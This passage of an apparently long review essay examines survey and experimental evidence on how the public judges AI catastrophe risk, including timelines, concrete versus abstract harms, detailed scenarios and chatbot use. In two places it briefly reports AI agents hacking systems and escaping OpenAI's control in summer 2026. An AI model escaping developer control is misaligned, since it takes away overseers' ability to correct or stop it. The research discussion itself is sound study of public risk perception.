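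The most relevant evidence on physical distance is about data centres, which house the computers AI runs on. In the October poll, 66% of Americans opposed building new ones in the country and 72% opposed one in their own community. Proximity seems to matter here, but people have practical reasons to object to a data centre next door, since it brings noise and may raise electricity bills. A loss of control over software that runs worldwide would not be nearer to some people than to others.

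Unlikelihood is also a form of distance, but in the survey by Brauner and colleagues, how unlikely an outcome was had little bearing on how risky Germans found it.

### When do people expect advanced AI?

Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety* reported in 2023 that the median American expected AI to have "general intelligence" in two years, and human-level AI and superintelligence in five. This is evidence against the idea that Americans neglect AI catastrophe because it seems far off in time. But *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* explains that the survey didn't define these terms, so some people may have been thinking of a somewhat better chatbot.

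Short timelines were common even before ChatGPT. In an American survey published in 2019, the public expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than AI researchers did. According to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, different definitions probably don't explain the gap, because a 2017 pilot that used a definition from a survey of researchers gave similar results.

Swedes seem to expect advanced AI much later. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports on a questionnaire sent to a random sample of adults in 2024, which received 1,026 replies. Respondents first said whether they thought each development would happen, and those who said yes then said when they expected it.

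| AI will lead to … | Swedes who agreed |
|---|---|
| major medical breakthroughs | 82.6% |
| a major increase in unemployment | 40.9% |
| a major improvement in living standards | 40.3% |
| a major deterioration of democracy | 38.7% |
| superintelligent machines beyond human control | 33.9% |
| machines that can do all types of jobs as well as humans | 28.4% |

Respondents expected major medical advances within six to ten years, but thought machines that could do every job were more than twenty years away. Doing every job is a demanding standard because it includes work such as plumbing and nursing, which may explain part of the difference from the American answers. It may also explain why more people expected uncontrollable superintelligence than machines that could do every job, since a machine could outwit people without being able to do manual work.

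About a third of Swedes said that superintelligent machines beyond human control would emerge. Fors Connolly and colleagues statistically sorted respondents into groups with similar answers. In one group, with 42% of the sample, 65% expected uncontrollable superintelligence, about 70% expected mass unemployment, and a similar share expected harm to democracy. In a more optimistic group, with 47% of the sample, only 11% expected uncontrollable superintelligence. People who expected AI to escape control therefore tended to expect harm closer to everyday life too. But the groups are based on what people thought would happen, and the analysis doesn't show whether those who expected these outcomes sooner were more worried.

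American polls test only indirectly whether people fear an AI catastrophe more when it seems closer. In March 2026, a Quinnipiac University Poll found that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. If a nearer date greatly increased fear of extinction, that fear should have grown, but YouGov measured almost the same level of concern in April 2026 as in April 2023. This is weak evidence, because people can be surprised by AI's progress without thinking it brings a catastrophe closer.

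Even if people who expect human-level AI soon were more worried, psychological distance might not be the reason. Suppose that once human-level AI exists, it carries a 0.2% chance of catastrophe every year. Someone who expects it in 2030 should put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 1 − 0.998⁷⁰, or about 13%, while someone who expects it in 2060 should put it at about 8%. The first person has more reason to worry, even if both find the danger equally vivid.

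### Changing the date

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang on the effect of timelines, though for job losses rather than catastrophe. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three messages, which said that "transformative AI" would cause job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Shorter timelines generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs or more supportive of measures such as retraining and a universal basic income. Taken together, the three message groups were more concerned than the control group but no more supportive of the policies, so the warning itself seems to have affected concern more than the date did.

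UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes the result a little differently, saying that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious. A small effect is possible. If the groups were equal in size, each had 610 people, so the margin of error for a difference between two of them on a yes-or-no question would be nearly 6 percentage points. The same account says the messages barely changed people's estimates of when jobs would disappear. If people didn't believe the dates, the experiment is better evidence of how hard it is to change expectations than of how changed expectations affect concern.

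A newer method does reduce the sense of distance. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two experiments in which an AI tool gave people personalised simulations of long-term policy risks. The simulations made the risks feel closer than a text written by experts did, by 0.36 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.38 in the other. They affected people's attitudes less reliably. Climate researchers had also found it easier to make a risk feel close than to change what people want done about it.

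No published experiment seems to have varied the date of an AI catastrophe itself and measured concern about it. The prediction that distance lowers concern is therefore untested for such a catastrophe, and the nearest evidence gives it little support.

### Emotional distance

A small Swiss study describes emotional distance, which is not among the theory's four kinds. Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson (2026), in *Risk Denial in the Age of AI*, interviewed 13 people about AI, expecting many to deny its risks. Instead, the participants recognised risks to jobs and privacy, but felt powerless and pushed their worries into the background. "Why expend the effort?" one asked. Meier and colleagues suggest that emotional distance and growing used to the risks both contribute to this passive acceptance.

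The participants also read a scenario about a discriminatory algorithm, a data leak or a blackout caused by AI. Afterwards, their average agreement that AI is good for humanity fell from 4.67 to 3.33 out of 10, and their support for stricter regulation rose from 8.25 to 9.42. But the study had no control group and used a convenience sample, and Meier and colleagues deliberately wrote alarming scenarios. The published averages appear to come from only 12 people, since several medians end in .5, which can't happen with 13 whole-number answers.

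Meier and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and the interviews can't show whether emotional distance leads people to accept AI passively or whether people who feel they can't change anything detach themselves to avoid distress. One participant described being confined to a world of chatbots as very distressing, so AI probably didn't feel distant to that person.

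## Do concrete AI harms worry people more than loss of control?

People rate AI harms such as hacking and job losses above human extinction. This may be because concrete dangers alarm people more than abstract ones, but it may also be because extinction is less likely than hacking, which already happens. In some surveys, people rate outcomes as abstract as extinction, including loss of control, about as high as everyday harms, which is evidence against the first explanation.

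### Headlines about extinction and headlines about bias

Critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited all 10,800 participants through Prolific and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology. Nobody took part twice.

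Each experiment had four main groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would not differ between groups.

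Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In the final experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. They rated existential risks well below immediate harms for capability and likelihood, but about the same for impact.

The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed average ratings. The last column gives the probability of a result at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted this probability because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if no headline had any effect, 69 unadjusted tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four apparent effects.

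| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
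| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one of the seven ratings fell, the May rating of impact, and the fall narrowly missed the threshold for significance. The larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The unadjusted p-value of 0.45 in June implies a margin of error of nearly 0.3 points, so a fall of up to about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale remains possible.

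This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence against the distraction argument as critics usually make it, which is mainly about institutions. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) describe its proponents' claims that talk of extinction attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems instead of present ones. They found no evidence for the investment claim and thought ChatGPT's success was a simpler explanation for the money. But a survey of individuals can't settle any of these claims. Freire and colleagues also note that Hoes and Gilardi's result doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

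In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said people were "much more worried" about present risks, but none of the study's three measures was about worry. People thought existential harm was less likely within ten years, which most AI researchers would also say, but that doesn't show how much it worried them.

The impact ratings are harder to explain, because people scored biased software about as high as the end of humanity, which would be far worse. This may be partly because of the scale, since anyone who gives bias an 8 can give extinction no more than a 10. Or people may have judged how bad each outcome sounded without comparing the two.

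### What Americans call a high risk

The ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026 asked Americans about possible consequences of AI's growth. The Pulse of NH gives the shares who saw a "high risk" of each:

| Possible consequence | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% | over half | over half | over half |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% | over half | over half | over half |
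| People lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| Humans go extinct | 33% | 40% | 34% | 24% |

Extinction ranks last by a wide margin, but the ranking of the other harms does not closely follow how concrete they are. Losing the ability to decide for oneself is a vague, gradual harm with no obvious victim, yet almost as many people called it a high risk as said the same of job losses. Hacking is concrete, but it is also how AI agents escaped their developer's control in the summer of 2026, so some of the 73% may have been thinking of criminals and others of an AI acting on its own.

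Politics also affects how the harms compare. Inequality scored 26 points above extinction among Democrats but only 12 points above it among Republicans. Inequality is no more abstract to Republicans than to Democrats, so Republicans probably find it less objectionable or doubt that AI will cause it.

The September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll made a more direct comparison. It found that 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous agents doing so. Another 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity, and 12% gave no opinion.

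Both options describe harm to humanity in equally general words, so concreteness can't easily explain the 19-point gap. Familiarity might explain it, because everybody knows of people who have used a technology to kill, but hardly anyone has seen a machine decide to kill. People could also reasonably think that misuse is more likely, as a plurality of AI researchers in the Cybernews survey did.

A forced choice, like Rethink Priorities' question about the most likely cause of extinction, can't show how seriously people take the option they reject. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, taken that month, in which people could express both worries. Most were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more were worried that people would use the models to harm others, which suggests that many people fear both.

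### Likelihood, severity and evidence

An unbiased person could produce the ranking in the ABC poll. Suppose she puts the chance of AI hacking secure systems at 95%, of mass job losses at 70%, and of extinction at 10%, the median estimate in the latest survey of AI researchers. If she calls anything above 50% a high risk, she will rate hacking and job losses as high risks, but not extinction.

She could also defend the opposite answer, because even a 10% chance of extinction is easily the largest risk on the list when measured by expected deaths. The pollster didn't specify whether "high risk" meant high probability or high expected deaths.

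People also have more evidence for some consequences on the list than for others. News reports cover hacked companies and laid-off workers, while the case for extinction rests on arguments that experts dispute. People who give more weight to evidence than to argument will rate extinction lower, even if they can picture it clearly. To show that abstractness lowers concern, researchers would have to compare outcomes that match in probability, severity and evidence and differ only in how concretely people imagine them.

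The German survey by Brauner and colleagues helps to distinguish people's views of extinction from their views of loss of control, although it wasn't designed to do so. Respondents rated the personal risk from loss of control about as high as the risk from AI that hires and fires people, and well above the risk from AI destroying humanity. Losing control of AI is hardly easier to picture than dying from it, so abstractness can't explain why loss of control scored higher than extinction. The difference also means that extinction's low ranking in polls is a poor guide to how people see loss of control.

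Some campaigners still believe that abstractness is the problem. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for messages that would move the public to act on AI. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each participant saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people respond to what feels concrete and immediate. The results for weapons of mass destruction don't fit that conclusion. Nobody has used AI to kill a city's population, but messages about such weapons did better than those about inequality and mental health, which are part of many people's lives. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this to current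 fears about global security.

Wording also mattered a good deal. One message, in which a speaker says an AI therapist made them doubt what was real, pulled the average for mental health below zero. Without it, the theme would have scored zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best about as often as worst. Each theme had only three messages, so an awkward sentence about extinction could have lowered its theme's average by a similar amount.

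The method measures only relative appeal, so a message can finish last and still persuade people. It also measures what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, rather than what they believe. Trippenbach and colleagues offer other explanations for why existential risk ranked poorly. One is that people push away reminders of their own death. Another is that people underestimate exponential growth and so find accounts of rapidly improving AI unrealistic. The researchers acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to warnings about AI.

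### Does detail make an outcome seem more likely?

Psychologists have tested how detail affects judgments of probability by adding it to the description of an event and changing nothing else. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known experiment, people read about Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who had protested against nuclear power and cared about discrimination. They then ranked the probability that she was a bank teller and the probability that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement. According to *Irrationality in humans and creativity in AI*, 85% ranked the second as more probable, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When people rated the probabilities on a scale from 1 to 9, "bank teller" averaged 3.5 and the more detailed description averaged 5.6.

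This is the conjunction effect, which also appeared in the forecasts about Poland. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* calls it one of the most reliable findings in research on judgement. However, detail doesn't always make an event seem more probable. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* describes evidence that people often take a weighted average of the parts' probabilities when they should multiply them, and that the effect depends on how believable the combination is.

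Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that people will lose control of AI, and she judges a story by averaging the probabilities of its parts, giving three times as much weight to the less likely one. If the story adds that companies will hand more work to AI agents, which she thinks is 90% likely, the average is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 90%, or 30%, so the story seems three times as probable as loss of control alone. If it instead adds that the AI kills people with swarms of tiny machines, which she thinks is only 2% likely, the average is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10%, or 4%, so the detail makes the danger seem less likely. Both averages are too high, because the probability that both parts are true can't exceed the probability of the less likely part.

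Some researchers doubt that the conjunction effect is an error. In *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018) argue that the rule people appear to break assumes that all observers share the same knowledge, whereas in everyday life people are alert to the chance of learning something from what they hear or see. This objection has some force for AI, because a reader who has never understood how software could escape human control learns something from a step-by-step account and may have good reason to raise her estimate. But to be consistent, she should also raise her estimate of the general claim until it is at least as high as her estimate of the story.

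Trying to imagine a harm can also make it seem less likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues told students about an illness that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students read about symptoms that were easy to imagine, such as headaches, muscle aches and low energy. Others read about symptoms that were hard to imagine, including an inflamed liver and a vague sense of disorientation. Students who imagined the first illness thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who tried to imagine the second thought they were less likely to, apparently because they took their difficulty imagining it as a sign that it wouldn't happen.

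The experiment fits the absurdity heuristic better than the Linda problem does, because an AI takeover is more like the inflamed liver, which was hard to imagine, than the headache, which was easy. Asking people to picture a takeover might therefore reassure them. However, the students were judging their own chance of getting an illness, and they had no existing images of the invented disease, whereas films have given most people images of an AI takeover.

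### More and less detailed accounts of AI risk

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether the public finds a detailed account of losing control of AI more probable than a bare statement of it. The closest evidence comes from AI researchers, whose answers to two versions of a question about human extinction or disempowerment are reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One version asked about AI advances in general causing this outcome, and the other about a failure to control AI causing it. The second can't be more probable than the first, because it is one of the ways the first could happen, yet the median answer was 10% for the second and 5% for the first.

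Each researcher answered only one version, so none contradicted themselves. The medians may also exaggerate the difference, because answers cluster on round numbers. But if naming loss of control had made extinction harder to believe, the version that named it should have drawn lower estimates. YouGov found a similar pattern among the public in 2026, when slightly more people were concerned about AI ending the human race than about "a technology" doing so.

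These questions added only a few words. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes a study using whole stories, which Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis. 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. Half the stories followed one victim, and the rest gave statistics about the scale of the problem. Every story increased concern, but those about one victim increased it by only 0.06 points more than those with statistics.

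The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was the only one set in a hypothetical future, while the others came from news reports. People therefore took an unprecedented danger seriously when they could picture one person suffering from it. However, the story was about misuse, and chemical weapons have killed people before.

*The As-If Machine* tested more detailed scenarios, though on other subjects. Participants spent about six minutes writing with an AI tool about their own lives in an imagined situation, either during a cyberattack on satellites or after cuts to medical training had delayed an appointment with a specialist. Compared with reading a prepared story, this increased support for protecting satellites by 0.54 standard deviations and support for science funding by only 0.16. Support for science funding rose by 0.32 among people who knew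 little about the subject and hardly changed among the rest.

Most people know little about how they might lose control of AI, so a personal account could affect them more than it would an expert. But the experiments measured support for policies, not how likely people thought the events were. The prepared story about satellites also described everyday consequences, so the gain may have come from making the story personal or from the effort of writing it.

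A commenter on Ward's study doubted that it applied to AI takeover at all, because accounts of a takeover have to be very specific and specific accounts seem to backfire. This is only an impression, but it is consistent with people averaging the plausibility of a story's details. Adding delegated work and a stolen password to the story may make it more convincing, while adding a swarm of tiny machines may make it less so.

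## Does using chatbots make people take catastrophe more seriously?

Using a chatbot probably doesn't make people take AI catastrophe more seriously, and it may have the opposite effect. In a British experiment from 2023, people who had just worked with ChatGPT were less likely than others to see AI as a threat to humanity. American polls show both AI use and worry about AI rising, but the heaviest users are the least pessimistic.

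### What a user might learn

Using chatbots could make catastrophe more believable by making it sound less absurd. Someone who watches a chatbot find the flaw in a contract has seen a machine do something that once seemed to require a person, and may find it easier to believe that a later system could outwit people. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) quotes a chatbot user who reasoned this way, writing that if a system's instinct is to "catalog my weaknesses", more powerful systems may "use people instead of helping them". But another user in the same study was "genuinely terrified" after following experts' discussions of AI risk, which people can do without ever using a chatbot.

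Using chatbots could also reassure people. Chatbots are useful, and according to the affect heuristic, people who like a technology tend to judge it safe. Harmless conversations could also reassure users, much as dry years reassure a household on a flood plain, but they are even weaker evidence of safety than the dry years. If only a system far more capable than today's could cause a catastrophe, today's conversations would be harmless whether or not the later system is dangerous, so by Bayes' rule even a thousand of them should not change a person's estimate of the risk.

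Users may also notice chatbots' mistakes. In March 2026, 76% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they could trust AI's information only some of the time or hardly ever. A person who catches a chatbot inventing a source may decide that it could never take over the world. But the same mistake could make an accident seem more likely if people put unreliable AI in charge of something important.

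If using chatbots mainly teaches people how capable AI is, users should turn out to be more worried about extinction than non-users. If people mainly come to like AI by using it, they should see less risk of every kind, including risks to jobs and privacy. If they mainly notice its errors, they should be less worried about a takeover but more worried about accuracy.

### Rising use and rising worry

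In April 2025, 37% of Americans said they had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about (Quinnipiac University, 2025). By March 2026, 51% said so. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. The share expecting more good fell by 4 points and the share with no opinion fell by 7, according to trend tables from Quinnipiac University (2026), so on balance the rise came more from people forming an opinion than from people giving up a favourable one. The share who said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI barely changed, going from 47% to 45%.

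Other pollsters' figures show a less consistent relationship. The table combines figures from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) and YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) with earlier surveys. Pew's figures on chatbot use come from *Polls*.

| Pollster | Use or knowledge of AI | Worry about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Have used it for research: 37% (2025), 51% (2026) | Expect more harm than good in daily life: 44% (2025), 55% (2026) |
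| Gallup | Call themselves knowledgeable: 64% (2024), 70% (2026) | Say it does more harm than good: 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| Pew | Use chatbots: 33% (2024), 49% (2026) | More concerned than excited: 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 52% (2026) |
| YouGov | Use AI tools at least occasionally: 59% (late 2024), 63% (2026) | Concerned that AI will end the human race: 46% (April 2023), 36% (late 2024), 45% (2026) |

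In Pew's surveys, concern jumped between 2022 and 2023, then stayed level while the share of chatbot users grew by half. Gallup's measure of harm fell for two years and then rose again. YouGov's measure, the only one of the three about extinction, followed a similar pattern. If growing use were the main cause of worry, worry should have grown with it.

A real effect could easily fail to show up in national figures, though. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults who use chatbots rose by 16 percentage points. Even if chatbot use made these new users 20 percentage points less likely to be concerned, the national share of concerned adults would fall by only 3.2 points (0.16 × 20). A year of bad news about AI could offset a fall of that size.

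National trends can also be misleading about whether using AI makes people more or less worried. Suppose half the country starts using AI and becomes a little calmer, while the other half reads about layoffs and becomes much more worried. Use and average worry will both rise, even though using AI made everyone who tried it less worried.

People's opinions about AI can change for reasons other than using it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed about 1,300 American adults in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who had used AI almost every day in the past month fell from 22% to 16%.

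Worry has grown most steadily among young adults. Pew found that 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited in 2026, up from 42% in 2023. Young adults also use AI more than older people. In Annenberg's summer survey, 15% of them had not used it in the past month, compared with 34% of people aged 65 and over. But fear for their jobs could explain the trend even if using AI had no effect on their worry. The share of under-30s who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

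### Users and non-users

Annenberg's surveys group people by how often they had used AI in the past month. Non-users had not used it, light users had used it between once and "a few times", and heavy users "many times" or almost every day. In June and July 2026, the groups differed widely on some questions and hardly at all on others.

| Expects AI to have a negative effect over ten years on … | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
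|---|---|---|---|
| the United States | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| the accuracy of online news and information | 57% | 50% | 49% |
| jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| personal privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

The 25-point gap between non-users and heavy users on the first question is far too large to be chance. If heavy users liked AI and judged everything about it by that feeling, they should also have been more relaxed about jobs and privacy, but they were as likely as non-users to expect a negative effect on both. They did expect milder harm, with only 26% expecting a "very negative" effect on jobs, compared with 41% of non-users. Heavy users were also less worried than non-users about the accuracy of information, so noticing errors doesn't seem to be the main effect of use.

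People can also be both enthusiastic and worried about AI. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77% of respondents felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70% felt worried about the potential risks, so at least 47% felt both.

Annenberg did not ask about extinction, so its results are only indirect evidence about catastrophe. They also can't show that using AI makes people more optimistic, because people choose whether to use it. Those who expect it to do harm may avoid it, and those who are excited by it may use it every day. About 34% of Annenberg's summer sample were heavy users, and 39% of the sample expected AI to have a negative effect on the country. The survey's figures imply that about 25% of the people who expected harm were heavy users, compared with 40% of the rest. If pessimists are that much less likely to take up AI, this self-selection could produce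 the whole gap in optimism between heavy users and everyone else, without AI use changing anyone's views.

*Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) examines this reverse path, using people's concern about AI's effects on society to predict how often they use generative AI. But most people who don't use chatbots may stay away out of lack of interest rather than fear, the reason given by 60% of American non-users, according to The Next Web (2026). Uninterested people may still differ from users in age, occupation or temperament, and any of these could affect what they expect from AI.

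YouGov (2025) found a similar gap in June 2025. Of people who used AI tools at least weekly, 27% expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 47% of all adults. Weekly users made up 32% of the population, so about 56% of everyone else must have expected a negative effect. The survey also asked about extinction, but the published account doesn't compare users' answers with non-users'.

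### Following the same people

Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both surveys, which makes a better comparison possible. Suppose 54% of non-users expect harm in the spring. By the summer, the figure is 46% among those who have started using AI and 52% among those who haven't. It has fallen by 8 points among the new users and 2 points among the others, so the estimated effect of use is a 6-point drop. If age, education or temperament makes some people more pessimistic than others by the same amount in both surveys, it can't explain why the two groups changed by different amounts.

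Even this comparison could mislead. Someone may start using AI because a friend has persuaded them that it is harmless, so their belief may change before their use does. If an employer introduces AI and announces layoffs in the same month, employees' views may change because of the layoffs rather than because they used AI. A third interview would help to establish which change came first.

Annenberg has published the average change for the whole panel but not for people whose use changed. The share of the panel who expected a negative effect on the country fell by 1.4 points, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. Margins shrink with the square root of the sample size, so for a group of 100 new users the margin would be about 3.7 × √(1,241/100), or 13 points. The panel data could therefore be used to detect a large effect of starting to use AI, but probably not a modest one.

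Comparing separate groups at two dates is riskier. Between spring and summer, the share of non-users who expected a negative effect on the country rose from 46% to 54%. That could be chance, because each group contained only about 200 to 250 people, or it could be because the group's membership changed. The share of Americans who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. If many of the people who stopped were already pessimistic, non-users as a group would have become more pessimistic even if nobody changed their mind.

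A study of employees at a state transportation department suggests that using AI can replace one worry with another. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) compares the same workers before and after a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software. Among those whose adoption held steady or improved, the share worried about accuracy fell from 76% to 46%, while the share worried about jobs and skills rose from 20% to 43%. These workers apparently found the assistant more reliable than they had feared, which may have made it look more like a competitor. They could also have heard about AI and jobs elsewhere during the trial. The study's list of concerns covered office work, not catastrophe.

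### People who say they know a lot about AI

Worry is related differently to claimed knowledge of AI than to use. In YouGov's late 2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were worried about extinction, compared with 36% of all adults. Only 12% of the sample, or about 133 people, claimed that much knowledge, so the margin of error for their figure is roughly 12 points. The difference between them and everyone else is only just larger than chance would explain.

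Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll provides a more recent comparison, although its question was about AI in general.

| Claimed knowledge of AI | Very concerned | Not concerned at all | Expect more good than harm in daily life | Expect more harm than good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 50% | 10% | 40% | 54% |
| A good amount | 39% | 5% | 40% | 53% |
| Just some | 35% | 7% | 33% | 55% |
| Hardly anything | 31% | 15% | 22% | 61% |

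People who claimed the most knowledge were the most likely to be very concerned, but they were also nearly twice as likely as those who claimed the least to expect AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives. They may expect to benefit from AI themselves while worrying about what it could do to everyone. Those who claimed the least knowledge were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on their daily lives, yet they were also the most likely to say they were not concerned at all.

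Not every study finds a link between knowledge of AI and worry about it. Travis M., in *What concerns people about AI?*, describes an October 2025 study of 403 Americans who rated 16 possible problems, including superintelligence and handing over more control to AI. How much people said they knew about AI did not predict their average concern. But that average included problems such as plagiarism and low-quality content, so it could hide a link between knowledge and fear of superintelligence alone. Only ten participants called themselves experts. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) likewise found that people who knew more about AI were more hopeful but had much the same fears as people who knew less.

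*Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) found that the 98 students who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely than the 175 who had not to agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They also expected AI to surpass human abilities sooner. The class may have changed their minds, or students who already thought AI would be powerful may have chosen to take it.

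Heavy users also hear more about AI. In Annenberg's summer survey, 91% of them had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about it, compared with 53% of non-users. People who become interested in AI are therefore likely both to use it and to come across experts' warnings. Using it might lower their fear of catastrophe while the warnings raise it, and a survey that measures only knowledge would capture the combined effect.

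### Assigning people to use a chatbot

An experiment can separate the effect of using chatbots from differences between the people who choose to use them and those who don't. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports one conducted in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom. Everyone did three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging the persuasiveness of two opposing texts, and answering questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged 504 randomly chosen participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

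People in the ChatGPT group were more likely to see AI as good for themselves and for society. They were less likely to see it as a threat to humanity or to support government limits on its use, and they did not think their own jobs were in greater danger. Before the experiment, Haslberger and colleagues had predicted that using ChatGPT would make attitudes more negative.

The tasks could show people that ChatGPT writes good emails, but they contained no information about whether AI might escape human control, so they gave people no reason to think AI poses less of a threat to humanity. The affect heuristic is a plausible explanation, because the tasks showed people how useful ChatGPT could be. But users in the British experiment also favoured more progressive social policies than the control group did, so they had not simply become complacent. Perhaps, as the researchers suggest, they expected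 AI to disrupt other people's lives.

The experiment has limits as evidence about catastrophe. All the participants already had ChatGPT accounts, so it mostly tested the effect of a little more use on people willing to try the technology. They gave their opinions in the same half-hour survey, and the effect may have faded within days. "Threat to humanity" is also vague enough to include mass unemployment. AI systems in 2023 could do much less than current ones, so using a 2026 system might impress or frighten people more.

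An American experiment from the previous month came close to testing belief in extinction directly. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes how Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano randomly assigned some of their 402 participants to talk to ChatGPT or one of two companion chatbots for at least ten minutes. Everyone then answered questions about AI, including whether they worried that it would take over the world. Most said they didn't. Hedrih doesn't compare the people who talked to a chatbot with those who didn't, so the article provides no evidence of how the conversations affected people's views. Hedrih reports that lonelier and more neurotic people had less favourable views of AI's large-scale impact, and that people more familiar with technology had more favourable ones. These traits could affect both how much people use AI and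 how much they fear it.

Ordinary chatbot use therefore doesn't seem to weaken people's tendency to discount catastrophes that have no precedent. Chatbots give people experience of capable AI, but not of an AI catastrophe. There is fairly good evidence that a short session makes people see AI more favourably, but only weak evidence on whether it lowers their estimate of the probability of extinction. No published experiment appears to have assigned people to use AI for months and then measured that estimate.

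### Chatbots and agents

Chatbots have become the typical example of AI for many people. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans in February which type of AI came to mind first, 29% named chatbots and only 8% named robots or something from science fiction. Robots were a much more common answer in Nader and colleagues' 2020 survey. The two surveys' questions differ, but the results suggest that experience has partly replaced the image of AI people got from films. If so, people may now picture a text box that answers questions when they judge whether an AI takeover is possible, and find it harder to believe than when they pictured robots.

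Fewer than 0.5% of Pew's respondents named AI agents. Because agents act on their own, their users are more likely to see AI do something they did not intend. That might teach them how control could fail, or they might trust agents more with every task that goes well.

Existing surveys can't distinguish these possibilities because they group people by how often they use AI rather than by what they let it do. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe every evening and someone who supervises a team of agents are both heavy users by Annenberg's definition. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 60% of Americans had used AI to look up an answer and 11% had used it for help with coding, but the published questions did not cover agents. Most users' experience is probably with chatbots rather than with agents like those that escaped OpenAI's control in the summer of 2026.

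## Do arguments, warnings and real incidents change people's estimates?

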